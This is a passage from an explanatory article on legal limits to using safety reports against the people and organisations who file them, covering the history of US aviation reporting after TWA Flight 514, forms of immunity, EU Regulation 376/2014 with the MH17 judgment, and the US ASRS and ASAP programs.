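# Legal limits on using safety reports to punish the organizations and people who file them

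## What is a limit on the use of a safety report?

Industries where mistakes can kill people collect reports of accidents, errors and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). The people and organizations that file these reports often have to describe their own mistakes, which may also be violations of the law. A use restriction is a legal rule that bars or limits the use of a safety report as a basis for punishment. American civil aviation has had such rules, on and off, since the late 1960s. Use restrictions now matter for artificial intelligence too, because the European Union and California have passed laws that require AI companies to report certain serious incidents.

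### Flight 514 and the move to NASA

The best-known American reporting system goes back to the crash of Trans World Airlines Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The aircraft was flying to Dulles airport, outside Washington, in cloud and turbulence. A controller cleared it for the approach 44 nautical miles out without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend straight to 1,800 feet, but the controller expected the crew to keep to the higher minimum altitudes on their chart. The aircraft hit the slope of Mount Weather, Virginia, at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) describes the misunderstanding.

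About six weeks earlier, another crew had made the same mistake on the same approach but landed safely, realizing only afterwards how low they had been. NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, identifies their airline as United in *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*. That January, United had started an internal program that let its pilots report safety problems without giving their names, and it had promised not to punish anyone based on those reports. The crew reported the mistake, and United sent a notice to its own pilots. The warning did not reach TWA. NASA's staff recalled in CALLBACK's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) that there was no generally accepted way to share it with other airlines.

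Some warnings did reach the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control. A United representative spoke to the FAA's tower at Dulles, and the US Air Force and TWA had already told the agency that pilots could misread the phrase "cleared for the approach". The NTSB listed the FAA's slowness to act on this as a contributing cause. But witnesses at the NTSB's hearing also testified that people kept unsafe conditions to themselves because they feared punishment, and they asked for a reporting system with immunity for the person reporting.

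In May 1975, before the investigation was over, the FAA issued a circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), inviting pilots, controllers and anyone else to report hazards. If any person involved in a violation reported it in writing within five days, the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved. The waiver did not cover reckless operation, crimes, gross negligence, wilful misconduct or accidents.

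This was generous on paper, but most aviation organizations opposed it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. People who had supplied information for that study believed that the FAA had manipulated the data or left it out. Another reason was that the reports would go to the agency that could fine the people writing them. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard, a lawyer who directed the system that NASA later built, blames people's reluctance to report to such an agency for the poor yield of earlier incident reporting programs.

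NASA did aviation research and had no power to discipline anybody. It signed an agreement with the FAA in August 1975 and began to collect the reports on 15 April 1976. Each form had a detachable strip with the reporter's name and telephone number, so NASA's analysts could call with questions. They then stamped the strip and posted it back without keeping a copy. For 45 days NASA also kept a record of only the date, time, place and type of each incident, so that the FAA could ask whether someone had reported a given event and whether the waiver applied.

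NASA received 1,464 reports in the first three months, and about 99 percent of the reporters gave enough detail for NASA to contact them. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, took this as a sign that reporters did not fear exposure. That is a fair reading, but reporters probably also gave their details because the stamped strip was their proof of having filed, and NASA could not return it without an address.

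### Who can punish the reporter

The person who knows most about an error is often the one who could be punished for it. An outsider can usually establish what happened from radar tracks and maintenance records, but why it happened is harder to establish, and often only the pilot who misread a chart can explain how it misled him. After a fatal accident, he may be dead. If he survives, Reynard points out, the legal and financial consequences of admitting a mistake give him good reason to say little. Near misses are unusually useful for learning why errors happen because they leave living witnesses and usually no damage to pay for, but the witnesses must still be willing to talk.

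The threat can come from several directions:

- an employer, who can dismiss or demote;
- a regulator, who can fine, or suspend a licence;
- a prosecutor, who can bring criminal charges;
- a civil claimant, such as a victim's family, who can sue for damages. The law treats damages mainly as compensation, but a reporter deciding whether to write something down may not care about the difference.

A rule that binds one of these does not bind the others. United promised not to volunteer a pilot's identity to outsiders, but it could not stop the FAA from suspending a pilot whose violation the FAA had discovered by itself. The FAA's waiver bound only the FAA. When NASA took over, the FAA's new circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), required NASA to send any report of a crime to the Department of Justice without removing the identifying details. Neither promise protected against lawsuits.

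Whom the rule protects matters just as much. An airline and its mechanic can both break the law in the same event. Immunity for the mechanic then does not protect the airline, and an agreement between the airline and the regulator may leave the mechanic open to punishment.

### Protections that do a different job

A use restriction often accompanies other protections that are easily confused with it. Confidentiality controls who learns of a report or the reporter's name, as with the strip NASA returns. It doesn't protect a pilot if the FAA learns of the same event from another pilot. An evidentiary privilege keeps material out of legal proceedings. With this privilege, a court could not order an airline to give its internal safety reports to an injured passenger's lawyers, but the airline could still fire the employee who wrote one.

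A use restriction is aimed at cases where the reporter did something wrong and the authority learned of it from the report. Protection against retaliation, by contrast, covers the act of reporting. An airline would break an anti-retaliation rule if it demoted a mechanic for telling the regulator about skipped inspections, but it might not if it demoted her for skipping the inspections herself.

A limit on the use of a safety report also has to distinguish punishment from remedial action, which removes a danger through steps such as a repair order, retraining, or a recall. In its first circular, the FAA reserved the right to take any corrective step that safety required and said that such steps did not count as the disciplinary action it was waiving. Any sensible protection must allow this, because a report of a cracked part would be of little use to a regulator that had to leave the part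 flying.

Safety measures can be hard to distinguish from punishment. Retraining can keep a pilot off work for weeks, and a recall can cost a manufacturer far more than a fine. The usual test is whether the step is meant to address a continuing danger or to respond to a past fault, but this may not reassure a reporter who expects to lose money either way.

### Six forms of protection

Restrictions on the use of a safety report vary widely in strength. Suppose a mechanic signs off an overnight check without inspecting one bracket in the landing gear. He realizes this at home and reports it to the regulator the next morning. Because of his report, an inspector pulls the hangar's camera footage, which shows that he never opened the panel. Separately, an audit scheduled months earlier finds the seal on the panel unbroken. Say the normal penalty is a 60-day suspension of his licence. The table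 lists the protections from weakest to strongest.

| Form of protection | What the regulator may still do to the mechanic |
|---|---|
| No-admission clause: filing a report does not in itself concede fault | Prove the violation with all three pieces of evidence, including what he wrote, and suspend him for 60 days. It may not treat the mere fact that he filed as a confession. |
| Penalty reduction: reporting earns a lighter penalty | Use all three, record a violation and suspend him for a shorter time, perhaps 20 days. |
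| Sanction waiver: the authority may find a violation but imposes no penalty because he reported it | Use all three and record a violation. He keeps his licence. |
| Use immunity: the report itself is not evidence against him | Suspend him for 60 days if the footage or the audit proves the violation. |
| Derivative-use immunity: the bar also covers evidence found by following up the report | Suspend him for 60 days, but only if the audit proves the violation without the footage. |
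| Transactional immunity: no punishment for the reported conduct, whatever the evidence | Impose no punishment, even if the audit is conclusive. |

In all six cases the regulator may ground the aircraft, have someone inspect the bracket and send the mechanic for retraining.

The ranking is rough because it mixes limits on the penalty with limits on the proof. If an audit already proves the violation, the mechanic would much rather have a sanction waiver than derivative-use immunity, although the waiver is lower in the table, because only the waiver saves his licence. If nobody else could ever have discovered the missed bracket, he would prefer either kind of immunity, because it leaves the regulator with nothing to prove its case, while the waiver still puts a violation on his record. That record can matter later because, under the terms Reynard quotes, a pilot whom the FAA had found in violation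 within the previous five years could not claim the waiver again.

Derivative-use immunity also requires someone to prove where each piece of evidence came from, which plain use immunity does not. An audit scheduled months before the report is easy to defend. If the regulator ordered the audit the afternoon after the report arrived, the mechanic would argue, probably correctly, that his report had led to it.

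Real rules combine these forms. Under the 1976 circular, reporting an ordinary violation in time gave everyone involved something close to transactional immunity. For reckless operation, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, the FAA could not use the report but could act on information "obtained independently" of it. The circular left open whether a lead from the report could ever count as independent, though NASA was to remove the names from every report that did not concern a crime or an accident. Crimes and accidents got no protection. The current circular, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), expressly extends the bar on use to information derived from a report and includes a sanction waiver for inadvertent violations.

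Specialists use the term "transactional immunity" differently. Reynard applies it to the FAA's later waiver, under which the agency may record a violation but imposes no penalty. Eisenbraun uses it only for the earlier rule, which shielded everyone involved in an incident once any one of them had reported it, and concludes that transactional immunity ended when the FAA narrowed the rule in 1979. In the table's terms, the later rule is a sanction waiver.

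### Honest mistakes, and reports the law demands

The exceptions for recklessness and wilful misconduct reflect a principle that safety specialists call just culture. Under this principle, authorities and employers do not punish people for honest errors in keeping with their training and experience, but do punish gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. The EU's aviation reporting regulation defines just culture in similar terms.

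If a supervisor called the mechanic away halfway through the check and he lost his place, he made a slip that a well-trained mechanic can make. If he knew that he had not looked at the bracket and signed anyway so that he could go home, he committed a wilful violation. The footage and the unbroken seal are consistent with both accounts. The difference is what he knew when he signed, and his own report is probably the fullest record of that. An authority that may not use the report therefore has to draw the most important distinction in just culture without what may be the best evidence. In 1976 the FAA gave its inspectors and pilots some guidance by listing conduct that it had treated as reckless or wilful in the past. The items include buzzing people dangerously close and taking off in an aircraft substantially over its weight limit, and each contains the word "intentional" or "knowingly".

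The definition fits a mechanic better than an airline, because training and experience are things a person has. For the company, the matching questions are whether it put enough people on the night shift and whether it knew that checks were being rushed. A principle meant to excuse human slips does not obviously settle how to treat the company in those cases.

Limits also differ by whether the law requires the report. Before the crash of Flight 514, crews had a duty to report faults in navigation equipment, but the FAA had no formal system for reports of unsafe procedures around airports. The 1975 program was voluntary and left existing reporting duties in place, so one event could call for both a mandatory report and a voluntary one. Protection is part of what it takes to get a voluntary report, because a mechanic who keeps quiet breaks no reporting rule. Where reporting is mandatory, failing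 to report is an offence, so the reporter has a reason to file even without protection.

Protection may still make reports more detailed in a mandatory system. Reynard argues that compulsory systems can bring in more reports, but that these tend to be superficial because the people writing them are unsure how the reports will be used. He ran a voluntary system and had a stake in the answer, but his explanation is plausible. A company can often satisfy a duty to report with a few sentences approved by its lawyers, leaving out the details that would have helped others avoid the same accident.

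## How does EU aviation law protect people who report or are named in a report?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff to report dangerous events, and it limits what anyone may do to them as a result. It has applied since 15 November 2015. It replaced a directive under which staff in some member states had better protection than in others. The European Commission described this difference in a paper on the old system, adding that people were afraid to report because they might be prosecuted, or punished by their superiors. The regulation applies directly in every member state, without the need for national laws to give it effect.

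Commission staff explain the regulation in a guidance document written with help from the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its opening chapter, EASA's *1.1 How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?*, concedes that EU laws are political compromises and can contain "vague or unclear" provisions. Several of the rules on punishment fit that description, and the guidance helps clarify them, but it does not bind courts.

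### One report, from the control room to the European database

Suppose an air traffic controller mixes up two similar call signs and clears the wrong aircraft to descend. It passes 300 feet from another aircraft. Nobody is hurt, but the regulation requires her to report the near collision within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. She reports it to her employer, or to the national authority if her employer has no reporting system.

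Her employer must have appointed one or more people to handle reports independently. They see her name and the names of anyone she mentions, such as her supervisor. Other staff may see the names only where this is "absolutely necessary" for investigating the event to improve safety. One of the regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, suggests keeping the department that handles reports clearly separate from the rest of the company, but the binding articles do not require this.

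The employer then has 72 hours to forward the details, usually to the national authority, or to EASA if EASA certified the company. The authority may therefore first hear of the near collision six days after it happened. Each member state chooses which body receives the reports. It can choose the accident investigation authority or another independent body, as the United States did with NASA, but it can also choose the civil aviation authority, which regulates the people who write the reports.

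No member state may record personal details in its national database. Staff at the national authority can still see the name of someone who reports to them directly, but they must keep it confidential. If the reporter's employer finds a safety risk, it must send the authority any preliminary analysis within 30 days of the report and normally a final one within three months. The authority has 30 days from entering the report in its own database to copy it to the European Central Repository, which every aviation regulator and accident investigation authority in the EU can read online.

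By then the report no longer includes the controller's name, but it still includes the date, the place, a narrative and the name of the air traffic unit. A colleague with access to the roster could probably work out who was on duty. The regulation distinguishes "disidentified" information, which has lost its personal data, from "anonymised" information, which has also lost the company's name and any other detail that could reveal who was involved. Information in the databases need only be disidentified. Airlines, manufacturers and researchers can ask for extracts, but they normally get only totals or anonymised reports for events outside their own operations or field of activity.

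### What nobody may do with the report

Article 15 bars member states, EASA and companies from using the information in reports to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose except maintaining or improving aviation safety. The part of EASA's guidance for national authorities that begins with *4.1 What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?* applies this limit inside an authority as well as outside it. An official who handles reports could not simply pass a controller's account to a colleague who handles fines.

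Article 16 deals with the people. It has separate rules for the state, for disciplinary and administrative proceedings, and for employers.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Article 16(6) | The state | Starting proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent violation that it knows of only because someone reported it |
| Article 16(7) | Anyone running disciplinary or administrative proceedings under national law | Using information in the report against the reporter or a person mentioned in it |
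| Article 16(9) | Employers, and companies that use contract staff | Treating the reporter or a person mentioned worse because of what the reporter told them |

The rule for the state comes close to transactional immunity because it stops a case from starting, but it applies only if the state learned of the mistake solely through a report. If the pilot of the other aircraft reports the near collision and the controller does not, the plain wording still protects the controller, because the state knows of her mistake only through the pilot's report. If the state also learned of the mistake another way, she loses this protection, even if she reported it within the hour.

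Radar systems can flag aircraft that come too close to each other, and EASA's guidance puts automatic sources such as radar track analysis and flight data monitoring outside the regulation. An authority that learns of a near collision from such a source can start proceedings, which could happen often in air traffic control.

It must then prove its case without her report, because Article 16(7) gives her use immunity. Articles 15 and 16(7) don't settle whether she also has derivative-use immunity. Article 16(7) covers information "contained in" reports, while Article 15 covers information "derived from" them. If an inspector pulled the radar recording because of her report, her lawyer could argue that Article 15 keeps the recording out of evidence. The inspector would answer that it existed before she wrote the report.

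According to a recital, a person mentioned in a report should lose protection and face penalties if they had a duty to report the same event and deliberately did not. Article 16 contains no such exception, and a recital is not binding by itself, so an authority that relied on the recital alone would have a weak legal basis for removing protection. It could still penalize the failure to report as a separate breach.

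The regulation does not stop an injured passenger from suing, because it leaves civil claims by third parties to national law. Member states may strengthen its protections, for instance by extending Article 16(7) to civil and criminal trials, but may not weaken them.

### When the protection falls away

All three rules in the table have the same two exceptions. One is wilful misconduct, which the regulation does not define. The other has several elements, and a case must meet all of them:

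- there was an obvious risk;
- the person's disregard of it was "manifest, severe and serious";
- the person profoundly failed in a professional responsibility to take care that the circumstances evidently required;
- the conduct caused foreseeable damage to a person or property, or seriously compromised aviation safety.

The exceptions use so many strong adjectives that they clearly don't cover ordinary carelessness, but those adjectives are less useful for deciding how serious a case must be for someone to lose protection. Although the regulation also defines just culture, whether someone keeps the protection depends on the wording of the exceptions.

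The controller who mixed up the call signs made an honest mistake. The near collision may well satisfy the last element, but she failed to notice an obvious risk rather than disregarding it. She therefore keeps her protection under all three rules, and a worse outcome would not by itself change that.

A routine shortcut is much harder to judge. Suppose the rules require two controllers on duty overnight, but for years each pair has taken turns to sleep, and the supervisors know. While her partner sleeps, a controller misses a conflict between two aircraft and reports it. Article 16(6) will probably not protect her, whether or not an exception applies, because it covers only unpremeditated or inadvertent violations and this one was planned. Her employer's power to punish her depends on what wilful misconduct means. If it means knowingly breaking a rule, she and all her colleagues committed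 it on every night shift. If she must also have known that her conduct was dangerous or unacceptable, the supervisors' tolerance counts in her favour. Their tolerance also makes the risk look less obvious, although any controller would recognize the hazard of one tired person doing the work of two.

She probably deserves the protection, but a lawyer could not promise it to her. That uncertainty is bad for safety, because the company can fix a shortcut that a whole unit takes, while an outsider may never see it.

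If she turns off the collision alarm because the noise annoys her, knowing that the rules forbid it, she commits wilful misconduct and loses the protection. This exception does not require damage, so it applies even if no aircraft came near another that day.

Unlike Article 16, Article 15 has no exception for misconduct. Read literally, it would forbid her employer to use the report to blame her even after Article 16 had stopped protecting her. That would make the exception to Article 16(7) almost pointless, so a court would probably apply the exception as the more specific rule. EASA accepts in its guidance that authorities can punish such conduct, but it describes the permitted use of the report as dealing with the danger.

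The regulation also does not specify who decides whether an exception applies. The employer will often decide first, because its staff read the report first. Employers must adopt internal rules on just culture after consulting staff representatives, but a company that left one controller working alone at night may still prefer to blame the resulting incident on her misconduct.

### Companies, and steps that are not punishment

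Suppose the near collision happened because the company had rostered only one controller. When the company passes on the report, as the law requires, it discloses its own violation of the staffing rules. The regulation is not entirely clear on whether the authority may fine the company for that violation.

Most of Article 16 is about individuals. The regulation defines a reporter as a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company, and lists "the protection of aviation professionals" among its subjects. It does not define the "persons mentioned" in a report, but its recitals refer to individuals and their fear of incriminating themselves. The rule for employers clearly protects only staff.

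Other texts give a company better arguments. Article 16(6) refers to inadvertent violations that the state learns of through reports, without specifying who committed them. Article 15 forbids using reports to attribute blame or liability to anyone. In *Occurrence Reporting*, its statement on protecting information sources, EASA also promises not to hold data against "the reporting parties" and refers to the trust of "all reporting entities". That wording seems to include companies, although the promise is subject to the applicable law. A company therefore has a good argument that the authority may not base a fine on the report itself, and a weaker argument that the authority may not start a case at all.

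International standards are more explicit. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, sets them in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The 2016 edition listed both individuals and organizations as sources that states should protect. It barred the use of safety data in criminal, civil, disciplinary and administrative proceedings, with broad exceptions, including when an authority decides that the needs of justice outweigh the harm to safety. ICAO required states to protect the sources of voluntary reports but only recommended doing so for mandatory ones, whereas EU law gives both the same protection.

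A company that avoids a fine may still have to make expensive changes. The authority must check how the company addresses the risk and, if the response is inadequate, require further action, such as adding a second controller every night.

Similarly for individuals, Article 16(5) preserves the power of member states and EASA to take any action necessary for safety. Commission staff write in EASA's guidance that this can include suspending a licence or sending someone for more training. The article sets no time limit and no test beyond necessity, so a controller who objected to a suspension would have to argue that safety did not require it.

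The article does not mention employers. They have a duty under Article 13 to correct the problems that reports reveal, so an employer can presumably take the controller off the console until she has retrained. If she loses shift pay in the meantime, she could argue that the loss is "prejudice" that Article 16(9) forbids.

### Prosecutors and the criminal law

*The law protects you!* (2024), a leaflet on the EU's reporting portal, aviationreporting.eu, assures staff that nobody inside or outside their organization will use their reports to blame them, except in cases of wilful misconduct or unacceptable behaviour. Criminal law weakens this assurance. Article 16(6) applies "without prejudice to applicable national criminal law", so the regulation does not stop a prosecutor from opening a case over an honest but careless mistake if national law allows it. Article 16(7) covers only disciplinary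 and administrative proceedings, so it does not keep the report out of a criminal trial.

Commission staff nevertheless maintain in EASA's guidance that Article 15 bars authorities from disclosing reports to the judicial authorities, though they accept that national criminal law determines whether a case may begin. On this view, a prosecutor who read about the near collision in a newspaper could investigate the controller but would have to do so without her report.

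According to the guidance, events under formal safety investigation are an exception. The EU requires such an investigation for every accident and every serious incident, which can include a bad near miss. In these cases, another law, Regulation 996/2010, allows a court or other authority empowered by national law to order disclosure, but only if it first decides that the benefits outweigh the domestic and international harm to this and future investigations. It may release only the data strictly necessary for the purpose.

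The regulation may allow wider access to reports than the guidance suggests. Article 15(4) requires aviation and judicial authorities to agree in advance how they will cooperate, balancing the administration of justice against the continued supply of safety information. A recital adds that these arrangements should cover access to the reports in national databases and their use. The guidance mentions access only for events under formal investigation, but the recital has no such limit. A prosecutor could reasonably conclude that the legislators expected some access to reports on other events.

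The case for giving prosecutors access to safety reports rests mainly on independence. Prosecutors and courts should decide whether something was a crime, and an aviation authority that withholds the best account of an event partly makes that decision for them. The authority may also have supervised the company badly, which would give it a reason to withhold the report. Some prosecutors are legally required to act. Italy's constitution, for example, obliges them to pursue the offences they learn of. Other people also get no such protection. A lorry driver who kills a cyclist through a moment of inattention gets no special treatment, even though an honest account would help to make the roads safer.

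Those who speak for aviation professionals reply that the controller wrote the account only because the law required it. A criminal investigation can cause her years of worry and perhaps the loss of her job even if no court convicts her, so she has reason to write as little as possible unless she knows that prosecutors will not read it. The legislators accepted part of this argument, since the recital that leaves room for national criminal law also acknowledges that fear of self-incrimination may discourage people from reporting.

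The reply is most convincing for a near miss that nobody else noticed. If access to such reports stops people from writing them, prosecutors gain nothing and everyone else loses the warning. The reply is weaker after a fatal crash, because prosecutors will hear about the crash anyway and the victims' families have a strong claim to a full account. The guidance roughly reflects this difference by letting courts weigh disclosure for accidents and serious incidents, but not for the many smaller events that people report.

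### The MH17 judgment

The EU's highest court has interpreted Article 15 in a case about journalists' access to reports. On 17 July 2014, a missile of Russian origin brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people (European Ombudsman, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-451/22*, 2024). In 2018 the Dutch broadcaster RTL asked its government for the 2014 reports on Ukraine in the aviation database, hoping to learn what the authorities had known. The minister found three reports on events in Ukrainian airspace and refused to release them.

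In *RTL Nederland and RTL Nieuws* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected RTL's arguments that the regulation required only "appropriate" confidentiality and that freedom of the press called for some disclosure. The court held that neither the public nor the media have a right to any information that national authorities hold about a reported event. It read "appropriate" as describing how authorities must protect the information, not how much of it they must keep confidential. It also found the restriction proportionate, partly because journalists could still investigate through other sources.

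The judgment is mostly about secrecy, but its reasoning also touches on how the information may be used. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated the ban on using the information for other purposes as following from the duty to keep it confidential, and it described the permitted purposes as those connected with aviation safety. A controller whose employer quoted her report in a dismissal letter could cite both points. The reasoning also gives companies some support, because the judges justified confidentiality partly by the need to keep the trust of the "natural or legal persons" who supply information to regulators, and legal persons include companies.

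The ruling does not establish much more than this. Nobody in the case was trying to punish a reporter, and the judges did not interpret the exceptions in Article 16 or its reservation for criminal law. They did list ways information can still be disclosed: authorities may publish anonymised reports, investigators may inform victims' families, and courts may order disclosure under Regulation 996/2010. The list includes no general right of access for prosecutors, which fits the Commission's guidance. But the judges gave the list to explain why the secrecy was proportionate, and they did not present it as complete.

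### Complaints and later changes

An employee who believes her employer has punished her for a report can complain to a body that her member state must designate. Nobody may penalize her for complaining, and she may also inform the Commission. The regulation does not require these bodies to be independent, although EASA describes them as independent in its slides on just culture. Commission staff only encourage independence in the guidance and leave the choice of body entirely to the member states.

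Under Article 16, the body advises the state's authorities on remedies or penalties. The article does not empower the body to reinstate a dismissed controller or fine her employer, so a complainant may need help from a court or another authority. Each member state sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". A recital mentions misuse of protected information and reprisals against reporters as conduct that deserves penalties.

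In its review after five years, the European Commission credited the regulation with more reports and more complete ones, but acknowledged difficulties in putting the just culture provisions into practice. A separate staff evaluation by the European Commission (2021) examined whether the regulation had reduced accidents and deaths. Euronews' *More than half of pilots say they flew while exhausted, survey finds* (2026) reported that trust in reporting systems remained low. Pilots may fear punishment, but they may also doubt that anyone will act on what they report.

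Articles 15 and 16 have not changed since 2014. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Occurrence Reporting* (2022) lists one amendment to the regulation's text, made in 2018, which changed only Article 3, on the regulation's scope. In August 2026, the EU's legal database still listed the 2018 version as current.

The 2026 changes concern what people must report and how the regulation fits with related rules. In January the EU amended its airworthiness rules on occurrence reporting, and EASA's *ED Decision 2026/005/R* (2026) aligned the related guidance with the regulation. Later that year the Commission added provisions on drones to the list of reportable events, along with a category for abnormal system behaviour caused by an information security incident. *EU occurrence reporting rules now include information security* (Papageorgiou, 2026) gives malware infections and compromised data as examples.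 A technician who reports that malware has corrupted a radar display gets the same protection as a controller who reports mixing up two call signs.

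## How do US aviation programs protect pilots and other staff who report?

US aviation relies mainly on two voluntary programs, whereas the EU has a single regulation. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which it set up in 1976 to take reports that people did not trust the FAA to handle. Under the newer Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), an airline, the FAA and usually a union agree to deal with employees' mistakes through training instead of punishment. A pilot has good reason to report the same mistake to both programs, because ASRS does not limit punishment by the pilot's employer.

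Suppose a controller assigns an airliner to 12,000 feet. The captain sets the autopilot incorrectly, and the aircraft climbs to 12,600 feet before the first officer notices and they descend. No other aircraft is near, but the captain has still broken an FAA rule. Mistakes like this are routine. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs a shared ASAP for charter operators. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) counts 1,072 reports from 292 members in six months. Lynch (2025), in *ACSF*, writes that 16 percent of them involved altitude deviations.

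### What NASA does with a report

The captain can report to NASA online or on paper. Two analysts with aviation experience read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If a report reveals a continuing hazard, they alert whoever can correct it, without identifying the reporter. After one such alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport committed to enlarging and moving a painted X on pavement that pilots might mistake for part of the active airfield.

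As in the 1970s, an analyst may call the captain before NASA returns the strip with his name on it. NASA removes any other identifying details and destroys the original report and any electronic copy. Fewer than 20 percent of reports go into the ASRS database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

NASA does not remove names from reports of crimes and accidents. Under the FAA's current circular, it sends both kinds to the FAA, and also sends crime reports to the Department of Justice and accident reports to the NTSB. Accidents include more than crashes. If the captain had pushed the nose down so sharply that a flight attendant broke her leg, the event would count as an accident, and the FAA would receive his report to NASA with his name on it.

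NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days of its reporting system and 8,841 a month in 2023. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The growth is an imperfect measure of how much people value the protection, because companies can also send NASA copies of reports from their own programs and because the count rises and falls with the amount of flying. The annual count fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet.

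Airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 of the 8,846 reports that NASA received in February 2026, while mechanics filed only 260. One possible reason is that a pilot who strays from his altitude knows a controller probably saw it and wants protection against a case that may already be coming, whereas a mechanic who misses a bracket may reasonably expect nobody to find out.

### The ban on use and the waiver

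The legal protection, often called "immunity", has two parts that work differently. First, an FAA regulation (14 CFR 91.25) bars the agency from using ASRS reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action, except when they concern accidents or crimes.

The ban is rarely needed, because the FAA doesn't ask NASA for reports and NASA doesn't hand them over. It would matter if the FAA got a copy another way, for instance in a box of company files. Its legal basis is also uncertain for some staff. The regulation's text covers "any enforcement action", but the FAA's circular describes it as covering enforcement under Part 91, the general operating rules for aircraft. On that reading, a mechanic who broke a maintenance rule in another part of the regulations would be protected only by the FAA's promise in the circular, which is not binding law.

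The FAA can still learn of the event from other sources, despite NASA's secrecy and the ban. Air Facts Journal says the agency usually has other information when it investigates a pilot who has filed. In the captain's case, the controller saw the aircraft pass 12,000 feet, and the radar data would prove the violation without his report.

This is where the second part, the sanction waiver, helps. The FAA treats a report to NASA as evidence of a "constructive attitude". It may still find that the captain committed a violation, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

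- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an FAA action under 49 U.S.C. 44709 that reveals a lack of qualification or competence. The FAA uses that statute to re-examine licence holders.
- No FAA enforcement action has found him in violation of the aviation statute or regulations during the five years before the event.
- He can prove that he delivered or mailed a written report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of the date when he became aware of it or should have.

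The captain would probably meet all four conditions. He knew of the mistake at once, so his 10 days began that day, and the time-stamped strip from NASA is his proof of when he filed. The 10 days once ran from the flight itself, but the FAA relaxed this rule in its 2011 circular, according to AOPA's *Time to file a NASA report*. The change helps a pilot who first learns of his mistake weeks after the flight, although the FAA could still argue that he should have known sooner.

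The waiver removes only the penalty, so a finding of violation can stay on the pilot's record, according to Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a law firm's note for pilots. That finding would bar him from the waiver if he strayed from his altitude again three years later. Only findings count toward this bar, so he loses nothing by reporting often.

The waiver has other gaps. It covers fines and suspensions but does not mention revocation, the loss of the licence. Air traffic controllers cannot use it because they have a separate program, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program. Since the waiver exists only in a circular, the FAA could narrow it by issuing a new circular, as it did with the earlier waiver in 1979.

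For an airline pilot the largest gap is that his employer could still dismiss him over the same radar track.

### The ASAP committee

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) also involves the employer. American Airlines began the first program in 1994, and the FAA published guidance three years later, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009). The current guidance is the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020).

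The airline, the FAA and the union, if there is one, sign a memorandum of understanding. They must use the FAA's template and cannot bargain over its terms. The memorandum can cover pilots, mechanics, flight attendants, dispatchers or ramp workers. It protects only the groups that take part, and only for events that happen on the job. A captain who strays from his altitude while flying his own light aircraft has to rely on ASRS.

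An event review committee made up of a company manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector reads the reports. The committee can interview the captain and anyone else involved. It then decides whether to accept his report and what, if anything, he must do to avoid repeating the mistake.

The committee decides by consensus, which means that each member must find a decision acceptable, though not necessarily the best one. Their superiors should not overrule them, and the FAA warns that a program will fail if they do. If the members cannot agree on a report that involves an apparent violation, or a question about someone's medical fitness or qualifications, the FAA inspector decides alone. So neither a hostile manager nor a sympathetic union representative can determine whether the captain's report stays in the program, and if the committee cannot agree, his protection depends on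 an employee of the agency that could punish him.

If the committee accepts the report, the FAA takes no action against the captain. Since October 2015, it has not taken even the mildest formal steps, such as sending a warning letter. This holds even if the controller reported him and another FAA office has already opened a case, because that office hands the case to the committee's inspector. This protection is close to transactional immunity. It also has an advantage over the ASRS waiver that pilots may overlook: an accepted ASAP report leaves the captain's five-year record clean, because without enforcement action there is no finding of violation.

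An ASAP protects the captain less fully against his own airline than against the FAA. The airline may not use any part of his report or interview to discipline him, but it may discipline him on information it obtained independently. If the FAA's control centre telephones the airline about the aircraft at 12,600 feet, the airline can act on the call even if the committee accepts his report.

The committee can require training, mentoring or counselling. For the captain, it might choose a simulator session on setting and cross-checking altitudes. If his report raises doubts about his competence, the committee can require retraining or a new examination. The airline should leave all of this out of his training record and personnel file. If he does not complete the work to its satisfaction, the committee excludes his report from the program, and the inspector refers the event to the FAA.

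The airline has more freedom in how it responds to the committee's recommendations. If the committee concludes that the airline's checklist makes the mistake likely and recommends a new one, the airline may adopt, change or decline the recommendation, and the program's manager need only record the reason. If a report reveals a violation by the airline itself, the FAA may handle the violation under a separate program for disclosures by companies.

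The first officer should file too, because ASAP protects people who report for themselves, whereas EU law also protects a person whom someone else mentions in a report. If only the captain files, the committee decides whether to invite the first officer to submit his own report. If he is invited but doesn't submit one in time, the inspector refers his possible violation to the FAA.

### When nobody else noticed

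Suppose instead that the controller did not see the deviation and it set off no alarm. All the evidence then comes from the crew's reports, so the program treats them as sole-source reports. Two people can file sole-source reports about the same event, so the captain's report still qualifies if the first officer also files one.

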